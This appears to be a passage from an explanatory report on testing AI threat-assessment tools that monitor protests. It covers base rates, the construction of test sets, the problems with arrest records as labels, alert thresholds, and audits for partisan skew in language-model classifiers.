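The Crowd Counting Consortium's newest total is roughly 44,000 protests in the first 16 months of Trump's second term, according to Phillips. GZERO Media's *Who’s protesting in 2026?* (2026) puts ACLED's total at more than 23,000 for about 14 of those months. Two extra months can't account for a gap that large, and much of it probably comes from the counting rules. The consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)* sets no minimum size, so one person with a placard counts. ACLED (2023) requires at least three people and may merge similar protests near each other on the same day. The same riot is therefore a smaller share of the consortium's total than of ACLED's.

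The consortium and ACLED also define trouble differently. The consortium records police injuries, participants' injuries, arrests and property damage in separate columns, and it never calls an event a riot. ACLED gives each event a single label. Its "violent demonstration" label covers fighting and vandalism, but also a road barricade at which nobody is hurt. The label applies both to protesters who came to fight and to those who fight back after police attack them, and ACLED warns in its codebook that it does not necessarily mean demonstrators started the violence.

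The measured share of protests that turn violent depends on what somebody reported. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *US Protest Events* cautions that "absence of events isn't evidence of absence". The consortium's coders leave the damage column blank if no source mentions damage, so a broken window that nobody reported is missing from the data, which lowers the violent share. Quiet protests in small towns are likely to be missing altogether, which raises it.

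Some of the gatherings that agencies have misclassified probably aren't in either dataset. The consortium excludes paid fundraisers, panel discussions and ordinary council meetings, and ACLED excludes party rallies. These rules would leave out the Republican fundraiser in Minot, the community meeting in Los Angeles and most of the council meetings about Flock cameras. Violence is presumably even rarer at such events than at protests, so a tool's precision on them would be even lower.

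The table shows the formula's results at several of these rates for the same tool, which flags 90% of violent events and 5% of peaceful ones.

| Base rate | Where a rate like this has occurred | Precision |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.1% | Injuries or damage at anti-Trump protests, April and May 2025 | 2% |
| 1% | The invented example | 15% |
| 3.3% | Property damage at racial-justice protests, May 2020 to June 2021 | 38% |
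| 7% | The most that ACLED's figure for summer 2020 allows | 58% |
| 17% | Violence at demonstrations where firearms were present, 2025 | 79% |

The 17% in the last row represents only about nine events, because ACLED recorded firearms at just over 50 demonstrations in 2025. The presence of firearms is still the best reason in these data to pay more attention to some assemblies than to others, and it is based on conduct rather than on a cause. It doesn't make everyone at an armed rally a suspect, because five out of six of those demonstrations did not turn violent.

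A vendor's results from abroad may not carry over either. Worldwide, riots made up 11.3% of the more than one million protests and riots in ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026), though that figure includes mob violence unrelated to demonstrations. A tool tested on such data would encounter far more real violence than it would in Ohio.

### Building a test set

National averages give an agency buying a tool only a rough idea of how it will perform locally. To measure local performance, the agency needs to test the tool on past events with known outcomes, and it should use only posts that were available before each event began. If the test includes later posts, such as complaints about tear gas, the tool will appear to predict outcomes that those posts already revealed.

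The test events should come from the whole area the agency covers. *Will historic protests against ICE shape the midterms?* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports protests for immigrants' rights in over 30% of US counties in March 2026. So a test built from famous marches in big cities would leave out many of the events a tool now assesses.

Most agencies review only the alerts they receive, so they can estimate the tool's precision but not how many violent events it misses. They also need to sample the events it didn't flag, which takes more work than it seems to. In the invented example, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged events are violent. A tester who checks a random 1,000 of them should expect to find about one violent event, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none.

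Even if a random sample of unflagged events contained no violence, the tool could still have missed some. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something does not appear in n random cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. Here that is 0.3%, or 28 missed events, which would mean the tool caught only 76% of the violence.

Starting with events known to be violent is more efficient. The tester takes 100 events that an outside source, such as one of the two projects or a hospital, recorded as violent, and checks how many the tool flagged. If it flagged 90, the true catch rate probably lies between 83% and 94%. The outside source should be one the tool doesn't read, or the two will miss the same events.

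A set assembled this way has far too high a share of violent events to measure precision. On 500 violent and 500 peaceful events, the invented tool would produce 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, a precision of 95%, compared with 15% in the earlier example. A buyer who sees very high precision should ask how many of the test cases were violent, then put the two error rates into the formula with a local base rate.

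The test also needs hard cases, which a random sample will contain too few of:

- sarcasm, such as "watch out, the knitting club is coming to burn down city hall"
- song lyrics about smashing the state, posted without the name of the song
- quotation, as when a reporter repeats a threat or its target posts a screenshot of it
- hyperbole, such as "I'll kill the mayor if this bus is late again"

Each harmless case should have a dangerous counterpart with similar wording. For the last case, it could be "I'll be at the mayor's bus stop at eight with my gun." Without these counterparts, a tool could pass the test by ignoring all violent language. The agency should score the hard cases separately because they are much more common in the test than in practice.

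At least three people should label each case without seeing what the tool decided or what the others said. Their raw rate of agreement will look excellent whatever they do, because nearly everything is harmless. Suppose that two of them read 1,000 posts and each marks ten as threats, but they agree on only six. They gave the same answer on 992 posts, or 99.2%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes the agreement one would expect by chance, gives a more sober result:

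kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.992 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.60

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. The two labellers disagreed about eight of the 14 posts that at least one of them considered a threat. The agency should keep those disagreements in the test and report them, because no tool can be reliably right about a post that careful readers can't agree on.

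The labellers also need a written definition of violence. The UN Human Rights Committee's is a good start, since it leaves out pushing and blocked traffic. For each violent event they should record:

- what happened, and how serious it was
- who did it: participants, counter-protesters, police, bystanders or unknown
- who used force first, and which source says so
- roughly how many people took part, out of how large a crowd
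- whether it happened at the assembly or after people had left it

The second and third items matter most. In 2020, protesters were reported injured at 288 events, and at 212 of those no police injuries were reported. The Ash Center article could not determine whether police, counter-protesters or something else had caused the protesters' injuries. The consortium's directors, Chenoweth and Pressman, wrote in *Black Lives Matter protesters were overwhelmingly peaceful, our research finds* that police or opponents had very often reportedly directed the violence at the protesters. A Berkeley report blamed misused crowd-control weapons for 203 injuries between June 2025 and May 2026, according to The College Fix's *UC Berkeley report* (2026). If the label records only that injuries occurred, all of these injuries count as evidence that protesters are dangerous.

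When a tool rightly warns that someone plans to drive a car into a march, an agency should score the alert as correct if it labels the driver as the threat, and as a misclassification if it labels the march as the threat.

Crowd size and timing matter because violence rarely involves a whole crowd. In Los Angeles on 28 March, the people who threw rocks and concrete had broken away from a gathering of more than 100,000. In Portland, the attack on an immigration building came at night, after a larger peaceful protest. Someone reading the organisers' posts might not have predicted either. A tester who labels the entire Los Angeles march "violent" will train the tool to treat an ordinary march announcement as a warning sign.

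### Why arrests make bad labels

Arrest records are an unreliable label for violence because they record police decisions, and police may arrest someone for sitting in a road. They are convenient, however, because police already have them and each one includes a date and a place.

In 2020, police made arrests at nearly 7% of the anti-racism events, while fewer than 4% involved property damage. Only about two-thirds of the events with damage led to arrests. Together, these figures imply that roughly six in ten events with arrests had no reported property damage. Some of those arrests may have been for assault, but a program trained on them would also learn to look for sit-ins. The gap was wider in April and May 2025, when police arrested protesters at 20 events and injuries or damage occurred at no more than five.

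The Ash Center's *An Empirical Overview of Recent Pro-Palestine Protests at U.S. Schools* found reports of property damage on only 33 of more than 3,700 campus protest days, and that the schools with the most arrests did not appear to have had more damage or violence.

Researchers sometimes count arrests as a sign of trouble. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Anti-Trump protests are making headway*, Crowd Counting Consortium co-founder Erica Chenoweth lists arrests, injuries and damage as indicators of whether protests are violent. Including arrests is cautious when the aim is to show that a movement is peaceful, because it can only make the movement look worse. In a tool's training data, it does harm because it can cause peaceful protests to be labeled violent.

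Suppose two towns each have 1,000 marches a year, ten of them violent. Police in both towns make arrests at the violent marches, but in the first town they also make arrests at 50 peaceful ones for blocking traffic. A program trained on arrests will rate marches in the first town as six times as dangerous. If the police respond by sending more officers, they will probably make more arrests, and the next year's data will seem to confirm the rating.

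This effect is hard to measure in real data. ACLED's *Confrontations between ICE and protesters* found that confrontations at pro-migration protests were more than four times as likely in states where the immigration agency was running major operations. More agents may have made more arrests, or angrier protesters may have gone where the agents were. Because the count combines arrests with violence, it can't separate the two explanations.

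Arrest counts can also understate trouble. While confrontations in Minnesota were rising, Minneapolis police made 203 arrests for serious crimes and 550 for lesser ones between the start of the operation and 28 January 2026, according to figures in the Washington Examiner's *Minnesota ICE protesters face few arrests despite continued unrest*. The totals for the same weeks a year earlier were 255 and 509. These figures cover all crime in the city, but the rise in confrontations isn't apparent in them.

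Sources do not even agree on what counts as an arrest. After a march that January, the City of Minneapolis' *City urges protests remain peaceful in federal shooting aftermath* (2026) described 30 people as "detained, cited and released" for blocking roads and damaging property. The headline of The Minnesota Star Tribune's *City* (2026) reported 30 arrests. The consortium's rules count a detention but not a citation alone, so one database could record 30 arrests that night and another none.

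Charges are no better, because they can change long after a program has learned from them. Activists who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge during a Gaza protest in April 2024 faced felony charges. By August 2026 those charges had been dropped, and seven of the activists received 30-day sentences and $1,000 fines, according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (2026). The blockade was disruptive and unlawful, but a database that recorded only "felony" would not have distinguished it from an armed attack.

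If an alert leads police to keep two hostile groups apart and nobody gets hurt, the test will count that useful alert as a false alarm, because prevented violence leaves no record. Vendors can fairly complain about this, but they can also abuse this argument by claiming every quiet march as a success. An agency should write down what it did after each alert, and credit the tool with preventing violence only if there is separate evidence of a plan, such as a seized weapon or a confession.

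The cleaner solution is a silent trial, in which the tool runs for some months without showing its alerts to anyone who could act on them. One outside person needs to read the alerts and have the authority to pass on any specific threat to someone's life. The agency then compares the remaining alerts with what happened.

### Choosing a threshold

Most scoring tools let the user decide how high a score must be before it triggers an alert. The right setting depends on what the agency will do next. Let p be the chance that an alert is correct, B the harm that acting on a real threat would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting makes sense when

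p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that phoning the organiser of a peaceful march does 1 unit of harm, because it takes a few minutes of two people's time and causes some worry. Sending armed officers to the same march does 100 units of harm, because it takes up a shift, scares people away and carries a small risk that someone gets shot. Preventing a violent event is worth 200 units. The phone call is then justified if the chance of violence is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Sending armed officers is justified if the chance is above 100/300, or about 33%.

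At 15%, an alert from the invented tool justifies the call but not the officers. The next table shows the results for the same 10,000 events if the agency makes the tool stricter or looser. Total cost is 200 per miss plus the cost of all false alarms.

| Setting | Violent events caught | False alarms | Total cost if alerts lead to a phone call | Total cost if alerts lead to armed officers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
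| No tool | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Strict | 60 | 50 | 8,050 | 13,000 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 2,495 | 51,500 |
| Loose | 98 | 1,980 | 2,380 | 198,400 |

If a flag leads to a phone call, the loose setting is best by a small margin. If it leads to sending armed officers, only the strict setting is better than having no tool. The middle setting, which looked acceptable at first, then does more than twice as much harm as having no tool.

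These results depend on numbers that people will dispute. The table assumes that every response to a real threat works, but a phone call often won't. If a call prevents violence only half the time, the middle setting becomes the best one for calls. A council member who thinks that armed officers reassure a crowd will put their cost well below 100. All eight reports of police injuries in the campus data involved police clearing encampments or breaking up demonstrations, which is some evidence against that view, though police may have stepped in where trouble was already likely. The agency should try several values and see whether its decision changes.

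The value assigned to a missed threat should depend on the harm, since missing a plan to spray graffiti is much less serious than missing a plan to shoot someone. The vendor can't set these values because it doesn't know what an officer will do with an alert. A police chief or an elected body should set them in writing before the tool runs, and use the same values for every cause. Even with equal thresholds, the tool may make more errors about one political side than the other, so this needs a separate test.

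For the million posts, about 0.09% of alerts were correct, which justifies having someone read the thread but is too low even for a phone call. If that reader keeps eight of the nine real threats and dismisses 99% of the 10,000 false alarms, 108 posts remain, and about 7% of them are real threats. At that rate, police could reasonably phone an organiser, but the chance of a real threat is still far too low to justify sending armed officers.

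## Testing for partisan skew

A tool can raise few false alarms overall and still raise most of them about one side. Partisan skew is a difference in error rates between political sides that differences in conduct do not explain. It is hard to measure because conduct has to be ruled out as the cause. If an agency received twice as many alerts about left-wing marches as about right-wing ones, the tool may have been skewed, but the left may also have held twice as many marches that month, or bottle-throwing may have been more common at them.

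An auditor can feed the tool matched texts, score it on past events, or compare the agency's alerts with an outside list of protests. Each method catches faults that the others miss, so a thorough audit needs all three.

### Paired tests

A paired test is the software version of the swap test for written rules. The auditor gives the tool two texts that are identical except for their political side, and compares the results. One might read, "Thousands of us will stand outside the governor's office on Saturday until he drops the abortion ban." The other would have "gun ban" instead of "abortion ban".

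1. Collect real posts about assemblies in the agency's area, including dull ones, and write a left-wing and a right-wing version of each. Change the cause, party or target, and leave the conduct, place, date and crowd size alone.
2. Ask people from both sides to read the pairs before anyone runs the tool, and drop any pair in which one version seems more threatening.
3. Run each text separately, with the keywords, settings and instructions that the agency really uses. If the tool's answers vary from run to run, repeat each text several times and take the majority.
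4. Count the pairs in which the tool flagged only one version.
5. Do the same with pairs that contain a real threat, to find out whether the tool misses more threats from one side.

Suppose that an auditor runs 400 harmless pairs and gets these invented results:

| | Right version flagged | Right version not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left version flagged | 20 | 30 |
| Left version not flagged | 12 | 338 |

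The tool treated both versions alike in 358 pairs, which therefore reveal nothing about skew. In the other 42 it flagged only the left version 30 times and only the right version 12 times. A tool with no skew would be equally likely to err in either direction, so the expected split is 21 to 21. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

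The tool flagged 12.5% of the left versions and 8% of the right ones, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 180 tests (p ≈ 0.005), so the tool is very probably skewed against the left on texts like these. The skew is moderate, and the true gap probably lies between 1.4 and 7.6 points. The auditor should report that range as well as the p-value, because with 40,000 pairs even a gap of half a point would be statistically significant.

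Someone should also read the 42 pairs. If most of the 30 came from one template containing the phrase "shut it down", the auditor has found a problem with how the tool handles that phrase, and the 400 pairs were not 400 separate tests. Opposite errors can also cancel out. A tool that is equally harsh on left-wing posts about the police and right-wing posts about guns would get a perfect overall score, so the auditor should break the results down by topic.

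Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 online comments that people had judged harmless, linking the comment to a discussion about Democrats, Republicans or something neutral. They asked the models to rate how toxic the comments were. The table converts their results into the number of extra comments each model wrongly flagged, compared with the neutral introduction.

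| Model | Extra false alarms, "Democrats" | Extra false alarms, "Republicans" |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 53 |

All three models made more errors about comments linked to Republicans. The largest gap, 44 comments in 5,000, is just under one percentage point. Even a gap that small would mean nearly 9,000 more false alarms about one side than about the other in a million harmless posts. However, the models are old, and the researchers used only one template and asked about toxicity, which is a looser idea than a threat.

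Wang and colleagues also asked models to explain their mistakes, and the models gave vague, formulaic answers about belittling or insulting people. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a model's own account of why it flagged a march.

### Error rates on real events

Invented pairs leave out much of what distinguishes real movements, such as their slang, hashtags and the platforms they use. The auditor therefore also needs to test the tool on past assemblies with known outcomes, sorted by political side.

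Raw rates of flagged content aren't enough to establish partisan skew. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) measured toxicity in 18.9% of left-leaning posts, 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral ones. The gap between left and right could mean that people on the right wrote slightly nastier posts, or that the measurement was slightly harsher on them. Rates also vary by topic. Posts about violent crime had the highest rate on both sides, so a movement that talks about crime a lot will look more toxic than one that talks about the climate.

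To separate differences in protesters' conduct from errors by the tool, one group of people should label what happened at each event, and a different group should label its political side. The first group should record specific acts, such as "someone broke a window", rather than general impressions, which police behavior can affect. *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* describes a survey experiment in which observers were more likely to call protesters violent when the police had turned out in force. The auditor then runs the tool on posts from before each event and compares the two sides on the share of peaceful events the tool flagged and the share of violent events it missed.

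This takes a lot of events. Suppose the tool flags 5% of one side's peaceful events and 8% of the other's. The number of peaceful events needed per side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding of skew to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting this gap if it exists. With only 200 peaceful events per side, that chance falls to about 23%. A vendor could then truthfully report that an audit found "no significant difference", even though the audit would probably have missed a gap of this size.

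A single city may not see 1,055 right-wing rallies in a decade. It could test for larger gaps instead, since distinguishing a 5% flag rate from a 15% one takes only about 138 events per side. It could also pool its records with those of other agencies that use the same tool and settings.

Misses are even harder to compare. If a tool catches 90% of one side's violent events and 80% of the other's, detecting that difference takes about 196 violent events per side. If 1% of assemblies turn violent, auditors would need data on about 19,600 assemblies per side. Hardly any agency could collect that much alone, so local auditors will often have to report that they can't tell whether the tool misses more violence from one side.

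Testing on labelled events can show the direction of a model's errors even when the categories aren't left and right. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) examined how models confused battles with violence against civilians when classifying political violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. General-purpose models, especially Gemma and Llama, erred much more often in the direction that made the violence look illegitimate. The errors of AfroConfliLLAMA, which was specialised for the task, were almost evenly balanced, with a difference of about half a percentage point or less. Overall accuracy figures would not have shown this pattern.

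### Comparing the alert log with a count of protests

Those two tests examine only the software, while a field audit examines the whole system, including the customer's settings and the analysts. It compares the agency's alert log with an independent list of protests, such as the Crowd Counting Consortium's.

1. Choose a period and an area before looking at the alerts.
2. Take every protest on the independent list, and record its side, its size and anything participants did beforehand that might justify an alert, such as threatening someone.
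3. Match each alert and bulletin to a protest by date and place. Keep the alerts that match nothing.
4. Calculate the share of each side's protests that the agency flagged, first overall and then among similar protests.

The last step can change the result completely, as in this invented example:

| Size of protest | Left-wing protests | Flagged | Right-wing protests | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
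| Under 500 people | 400 | 20 (5%) | 160 | 8 (5%) |
| 500 or more | 200 | 70 (35%) | 40 | 14 (35%) |
| All | 600 | 90 (15%) | 200 | 22 (11%) |

The agency flagged left-wing and right-wing protests of the same size at the same rate. Its overall rate was higher for left-wing protests (15%, compared with 11% for right-wing ones) because the left held more large protests, so the gap is not evidence of partisan skew. The agency may still be misclassifying large, peaceful crowds on both sides as threats.

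An auditor should compare events by what participants did or planned before the alert, and should not adjust for anything the agency did because of it. Suppose skewed alerts lead an agency to send extra officers to left-wing marches, and the officers then make arrests. Comparing only marches with similar numbers of arrests would hide the skew.

The independent list will also miss some small-town rallies, so alerts about those rallies will match nothing on it. The auditor should sort the unmatched alerts by political side to see whether the list leaves out more of one side's events.

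Comparing the field audit with the paired test helps locate a fault. If the software treats matched texts alike but the alert log is politically skewed, the likely causes are the keywords, the choice of platforms or the analysts. If the software fails the paired test but the log looks balanced, the analysts may be catching its mistakes. In that case, cutting their jobs would let more of those mistakes through.

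### Why the measures conflict

The invented tool that catches 90% of violent events and flags 5% of peaceful ones has a precision of about 15% where 1% of events turn violent. Suppose that this is the rate on one political side, and that 3% of the other side's events turn violent. The tool works equally well on both, but its precision for the more violent side is

0.027 / (0.027 + 0.0485) ≈ 36%

People on the more peaceful side could correctly complain that 85% of the alerts about them are false, compared with 64% for their opponents. The vendor could answer, also correctly, that a peaceful march has the same 5% chance of an alert whichever side holds it.

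The vendor could raise precision for the more peaceful side to 36% by cutting that side's false-alarm rate to 1.6%, while still catching 90% of its violent events. But a peaceful march on the other side would then be three times as likely to trigger an alert, and its organisers would also have good reason to complain.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that tools predicting whether defendants will reoffend cannot meet several fairness criteria at once when the rate of reoffending differs between groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it makes the tool perfect.

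A short calculation shows how the proof works. Threat scores are calibrated if, among events with a score of 20%, 20% really turn violent, and so on for every score. The scores for each side must then add up to that side's number of violent events. Now suppose the tool is also balanced, meaning that peaceful events get the same average score, x, on both sides, and violent events get the same average score, y. With 10,000 events per side,

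9,900x + 100y = 100 (1% violent)

9,700x + 300y = 300 (3% violent)

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which describes a tool that scores every peaceful event 0% and every violent event 100%. Real tools make mistakes, so they can't be both calibrated and balanced unless the two sides' events turn violent at the same rate.

A vendor who promises a tool that is fair "by every measure" is therefore promising something impossible in most circumstances, and a critic can nearly always find a measure that the tool fails. An auditor should report all of the following for each side, with margins of error:

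- the number of peaceful and violent events, and who decided which were which
- the false-alarm rate among peaceful events
- the share of violent events missed
- the precision of the alerts
- the score that triggers an alert

The false-alarm rate deserves the most weight in judging skew because it is the risk that people who have done nothing wrong will be flagged. Precision is more useful to an officer deciding how to respond to an alert.

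An agency that finds a gap in false-alarm rates should keep one threshold for both sides and look for the cause. Setting a different threshold for each side to equalise the rates would mean treating identical conduct differently according to politics. If the tool is reacting to a slogan or a group's name, the vendor can change the tool's inputs. If the gap disappears among events with similar conduct, it isn't partisan skew by the definition used here. The auditor should also question the base rates, especially if they rest on arrest records.

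### What studies of language classifiers have found

A classifier can pick up political bias from the people who label its examples and from the text it learns from. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on both. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that labellers' beliefs and identities affect what they mark as hateful. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues found that models pick up political leanings from their training text, and that these leanings lead them to treat groups unequally in later tasks. Anyone testing a threat-assessment tool should therefore ask who labelled its examples. If a vendor's labellers were all retired police officers, or all graduate students, their shared assumptions are probably in the product.

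Civelli and colleagues went on to test whether an instruction can produce the same effect. They had language models play characters with extreme political views and classify 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which people had labelled as hateful. These are the shares that Llama 3.1 70B recognised as hateful:

| Group attacked in the post | Playing a left-wing character | Playing a right-wing character |
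|---|---:|---:|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

The model was more likely to flag attacks on its character's own side. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead flagged more posts of every kind when given a left-wing character. On a general test of hate speech, the characters barely changed the larger model's accuracy, which went from 78.0% to 78.3%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the skew.

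Although no sensible agency would tell its software to be a political extremist, a vendor might well begin its instructions with "You are a veteran counter-terrorism officer", which also assigns a persona. That persona would probably cause a smaller shift than the extreme ones did, and a paired test would measure the difference.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, provide some reassurance. They had eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families play political characters, and varied the wording of the instructions in hundreds of ways. The characters greatly changed the models' answers to a political questionnaire. One model moved from −2.7 to +6.9 on an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The characters' effect on hate-speech detection was modest by comparison, and model size and the group under attack mattered more.

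The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Debevc and colleagues used hate speech aimed at groups such as women, Muslims and Christians, and Civelli and colleagues also found only small shifts on such posts. The large shifts appeared on posts attacking political groups. Posts about a protest are much more like those, so the small shifts on other hate speech offer an agency little reassurance.

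Debevc and colleagues also explain why a model's score on a political questionnaire is a poor substitute for an audit. With the answers in their usual order, a model that always picked the first option would score 4.4 points towards the authoritarian end of the social scale, regardless of what the questions were. A very small model scored near the centre because its answers were close to random. A vendor could advertise either result as a finding about the model's politics.

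Other recent work suggests that the choice of model makes a big difference. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems on the same hateful sentences, aimed at 125 different groups. For sentences about "woke people", the average hate score ranged from 0.417 in OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 in Mistral's. For sentences about Christians, OpenAI's service averaged 0.814 and Mistral's 0.970. Mistral's service therefore treated the two targets almost alike, while OpenAI's scored attacks on Christians about twice as high as attacks on "woke people". That isn't necessarily skew, because most definitions of hate speech treat religion as a protected characteristic but not being "woke". But the distinction doesn't help an agency looking for threats of violence, and a tool built on such a system would still apply it.

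Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared models with heavy safety training to "uncensored" ones. The safety-trained models detected hate speech more accurately (69.0% versus 64.1%) and were less influenced by political personas. A vendor who offers an uncensored model as the neutral choice may therefore be offering the less neutral one. All of the models had serious trouble with irony. They were also so overconfident that their stated confidence was unreliable, and an agency shouldn't use it as a threat score.

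Deleting party names from posts before the tool reads them probably won't hide a rally's political side, because a model can detect it from other wording. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) analysed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found a single direction in a model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, that direction would rank them correctly about 94.5% of the time. Members of Congress write in more partisan language than most people do, so the figure for ordinary posts may be lower.

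Politicians' names can also skew a model's output. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and had seven models rate how positive each sentence was about the person named. The models gave more positive ratings to politicians on the left and more negative ones to those on the far right, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing real names with plausible invented ones partly reduced the unreliability. An auditor can use the same method, testing with both real and invented names.

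These studies measured hate, toxicity or sentiment, and none tested how models judge the danger of a planned march. The direction of the bias also varied. Wang and colleagues found more false alarms about comments linked to Republicans, while Civelli and colleagues found that the direction depended on the instructions. An agency therefore has good reason to test its tool, but it can't predict from these studies which side the tool will be harder on. It also can't assume that newer models will solve the problem, since three of the studies found some biases to be stronger in larger or more advanced models.

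### The AI companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of six chatbots using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for an essay supporting one party's healthcare policy and the same request for the other party's. A Claude model then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
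|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Using one company's model to grade its competitors is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked for this problem by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement between models could mean that both grade well or that both make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

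OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A model graded the answers for faults such as expressing a personal opinion, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on emotional ones. Strongly liberal questions had the most effect. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, partly because people rarely ask it slanted questions.

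These tests are useful for chatbots, where the political views at issue are the user's, and the user can see the answer and argue with it. Threat-assessment tools process the political views of strangers, who will probably never learn that a model read their posts. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still flag gun-rights rallies more often than gun-control rallies. Neither company's test measures false alarms or missed threats, and both concentrate on American politics.

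Anthropic tested its own models with the instructions from its consumer app, and found that such instructions can appreciably affect even-handedness. A threat-assessment vendor writes its own instructions, and Anthropic notes that businesses building on its models can configure them to reflect their own values. The newest models in both tests date from 2025. Customers should ask a vendor that cites these scores for a paired test of its current product, run with their own settings.

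### How police treat left-wing and right-wing protests

Police behaviour is relevant because some tools learn from the arrest records it produces, and because officers decide what to do with an alert. In January 2021 the Guardian used ACLED's data to compare police responses. Mother Jones' *Study Says Police Use Force Far More Against Left-Wing Protests* (2021) reports that police used force at about 4.7% of left-wing demonstrations and 1.4% of right-wing ones.

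Differences in conduct explain little of this gap. About 94% of the left-wing protests and 96% of the right-wing ones were peaceful, according to The Independent. Police used force at 1.8% of peaceful left-wing protests and 0.5% of peaceful right-wing ones (The Hill, *Police three times more likely to use force against left-wing protests*).

Looking only at peaceful protests controls only roughly for conduct, because a candlelit vigil and a crowd blocking a motorway at midnight are both peaceful, but police are much more likely to break up the crowd. The labels also ignored whether any violence was a response to police action, so some left-wing protests may have counted as violent only because of how the police behaved. The right-wing figure rests on very few cases, since there were 2,295 right-wing protests and 0.5% of the peaceful ones is only about 11 events. The gap is too large to be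 due to chance, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to nearly seven.

Other figures show the same pattern but have weaker controls. ACLED (2021) summarises a FiveThirtyEight article which found that when police intervened in protests from May to November 2020, they used force 51% of the time at left-wing protests and 34% of the time at right-wing ones. Generocity (2021) describes the work of a researcher named Wood, who counted arrests at protests that drew counter-protesters. Police arrested 279 left-leaning protesters at 51 events and 26 right-leaning ones at 12 events, or 5.5 and 2.2 per event. Wood couldn't always establish crowd sizes, so the higher average for left-leaning protesters may reflect larger crowds rather than harsher policing.

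ACLED's *A Year of Racial Justice Protests* (2021), often mentioned alongside these comparisons, compares Black Lives Matter protests with all others, including other left-wing ones. When police intervened in peaceful protests, they used force 37% of the time at Black Lives Matter protests and under 20% of the time at others.

That difference suggests that a protest's cause may matter more than its political side. Reynolds-Stenson (2017) analysed more than 7,000 protests in New York state between 1960 and 1995. Police responded more aggressively to protests against police brutality than to others, even when the analysis controlled for how threatening each event was. The data are old, but this method accounts for conduct much better than sorting protests into peaceful and violent. *From Protest Permits to Pepper Spray*, a more recent statistical study, found that the threat posed by the situation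 had the most significant effect on police responses, and that a protest's support for Black lives also made a more repressive response much more likely.

Police may react most strongly to protests against the police. A force that tests its tool only on Democratic and Republican events could miss this. Its tests should also include pairs of events that differ only in their attitude to the police, such as a march against police brutality and a Back the Blue rally in support of officers, with the same crowd, route and language.

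### Deciding who is on which side

All these tests require someone to sort protests into left and right, but many protests fit neither group. Opponents of Flock cameras and of data centres come from both parties, and Taylor Swift fans' anger at Ticketmaster isn't partisan. The auditor should put such causes in a third group and report the tool's error rate for that group too. Otherwise a tool could pass by treating the two big parties equally while flagging every small or eccentric movement that has no lobby to complain on its behalf.

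Testing opposing positions on a single question, such as whether to build a data centre, is better still, because nobody then has to decide which position is left-wing. But testing more questions raises the chance of a fluke. If an auditor tests 20 causes at the 5% level and the tool has no skew, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and require p below 0.0025 for each cause, though the auditor then needs more pairs to detect the same skew.

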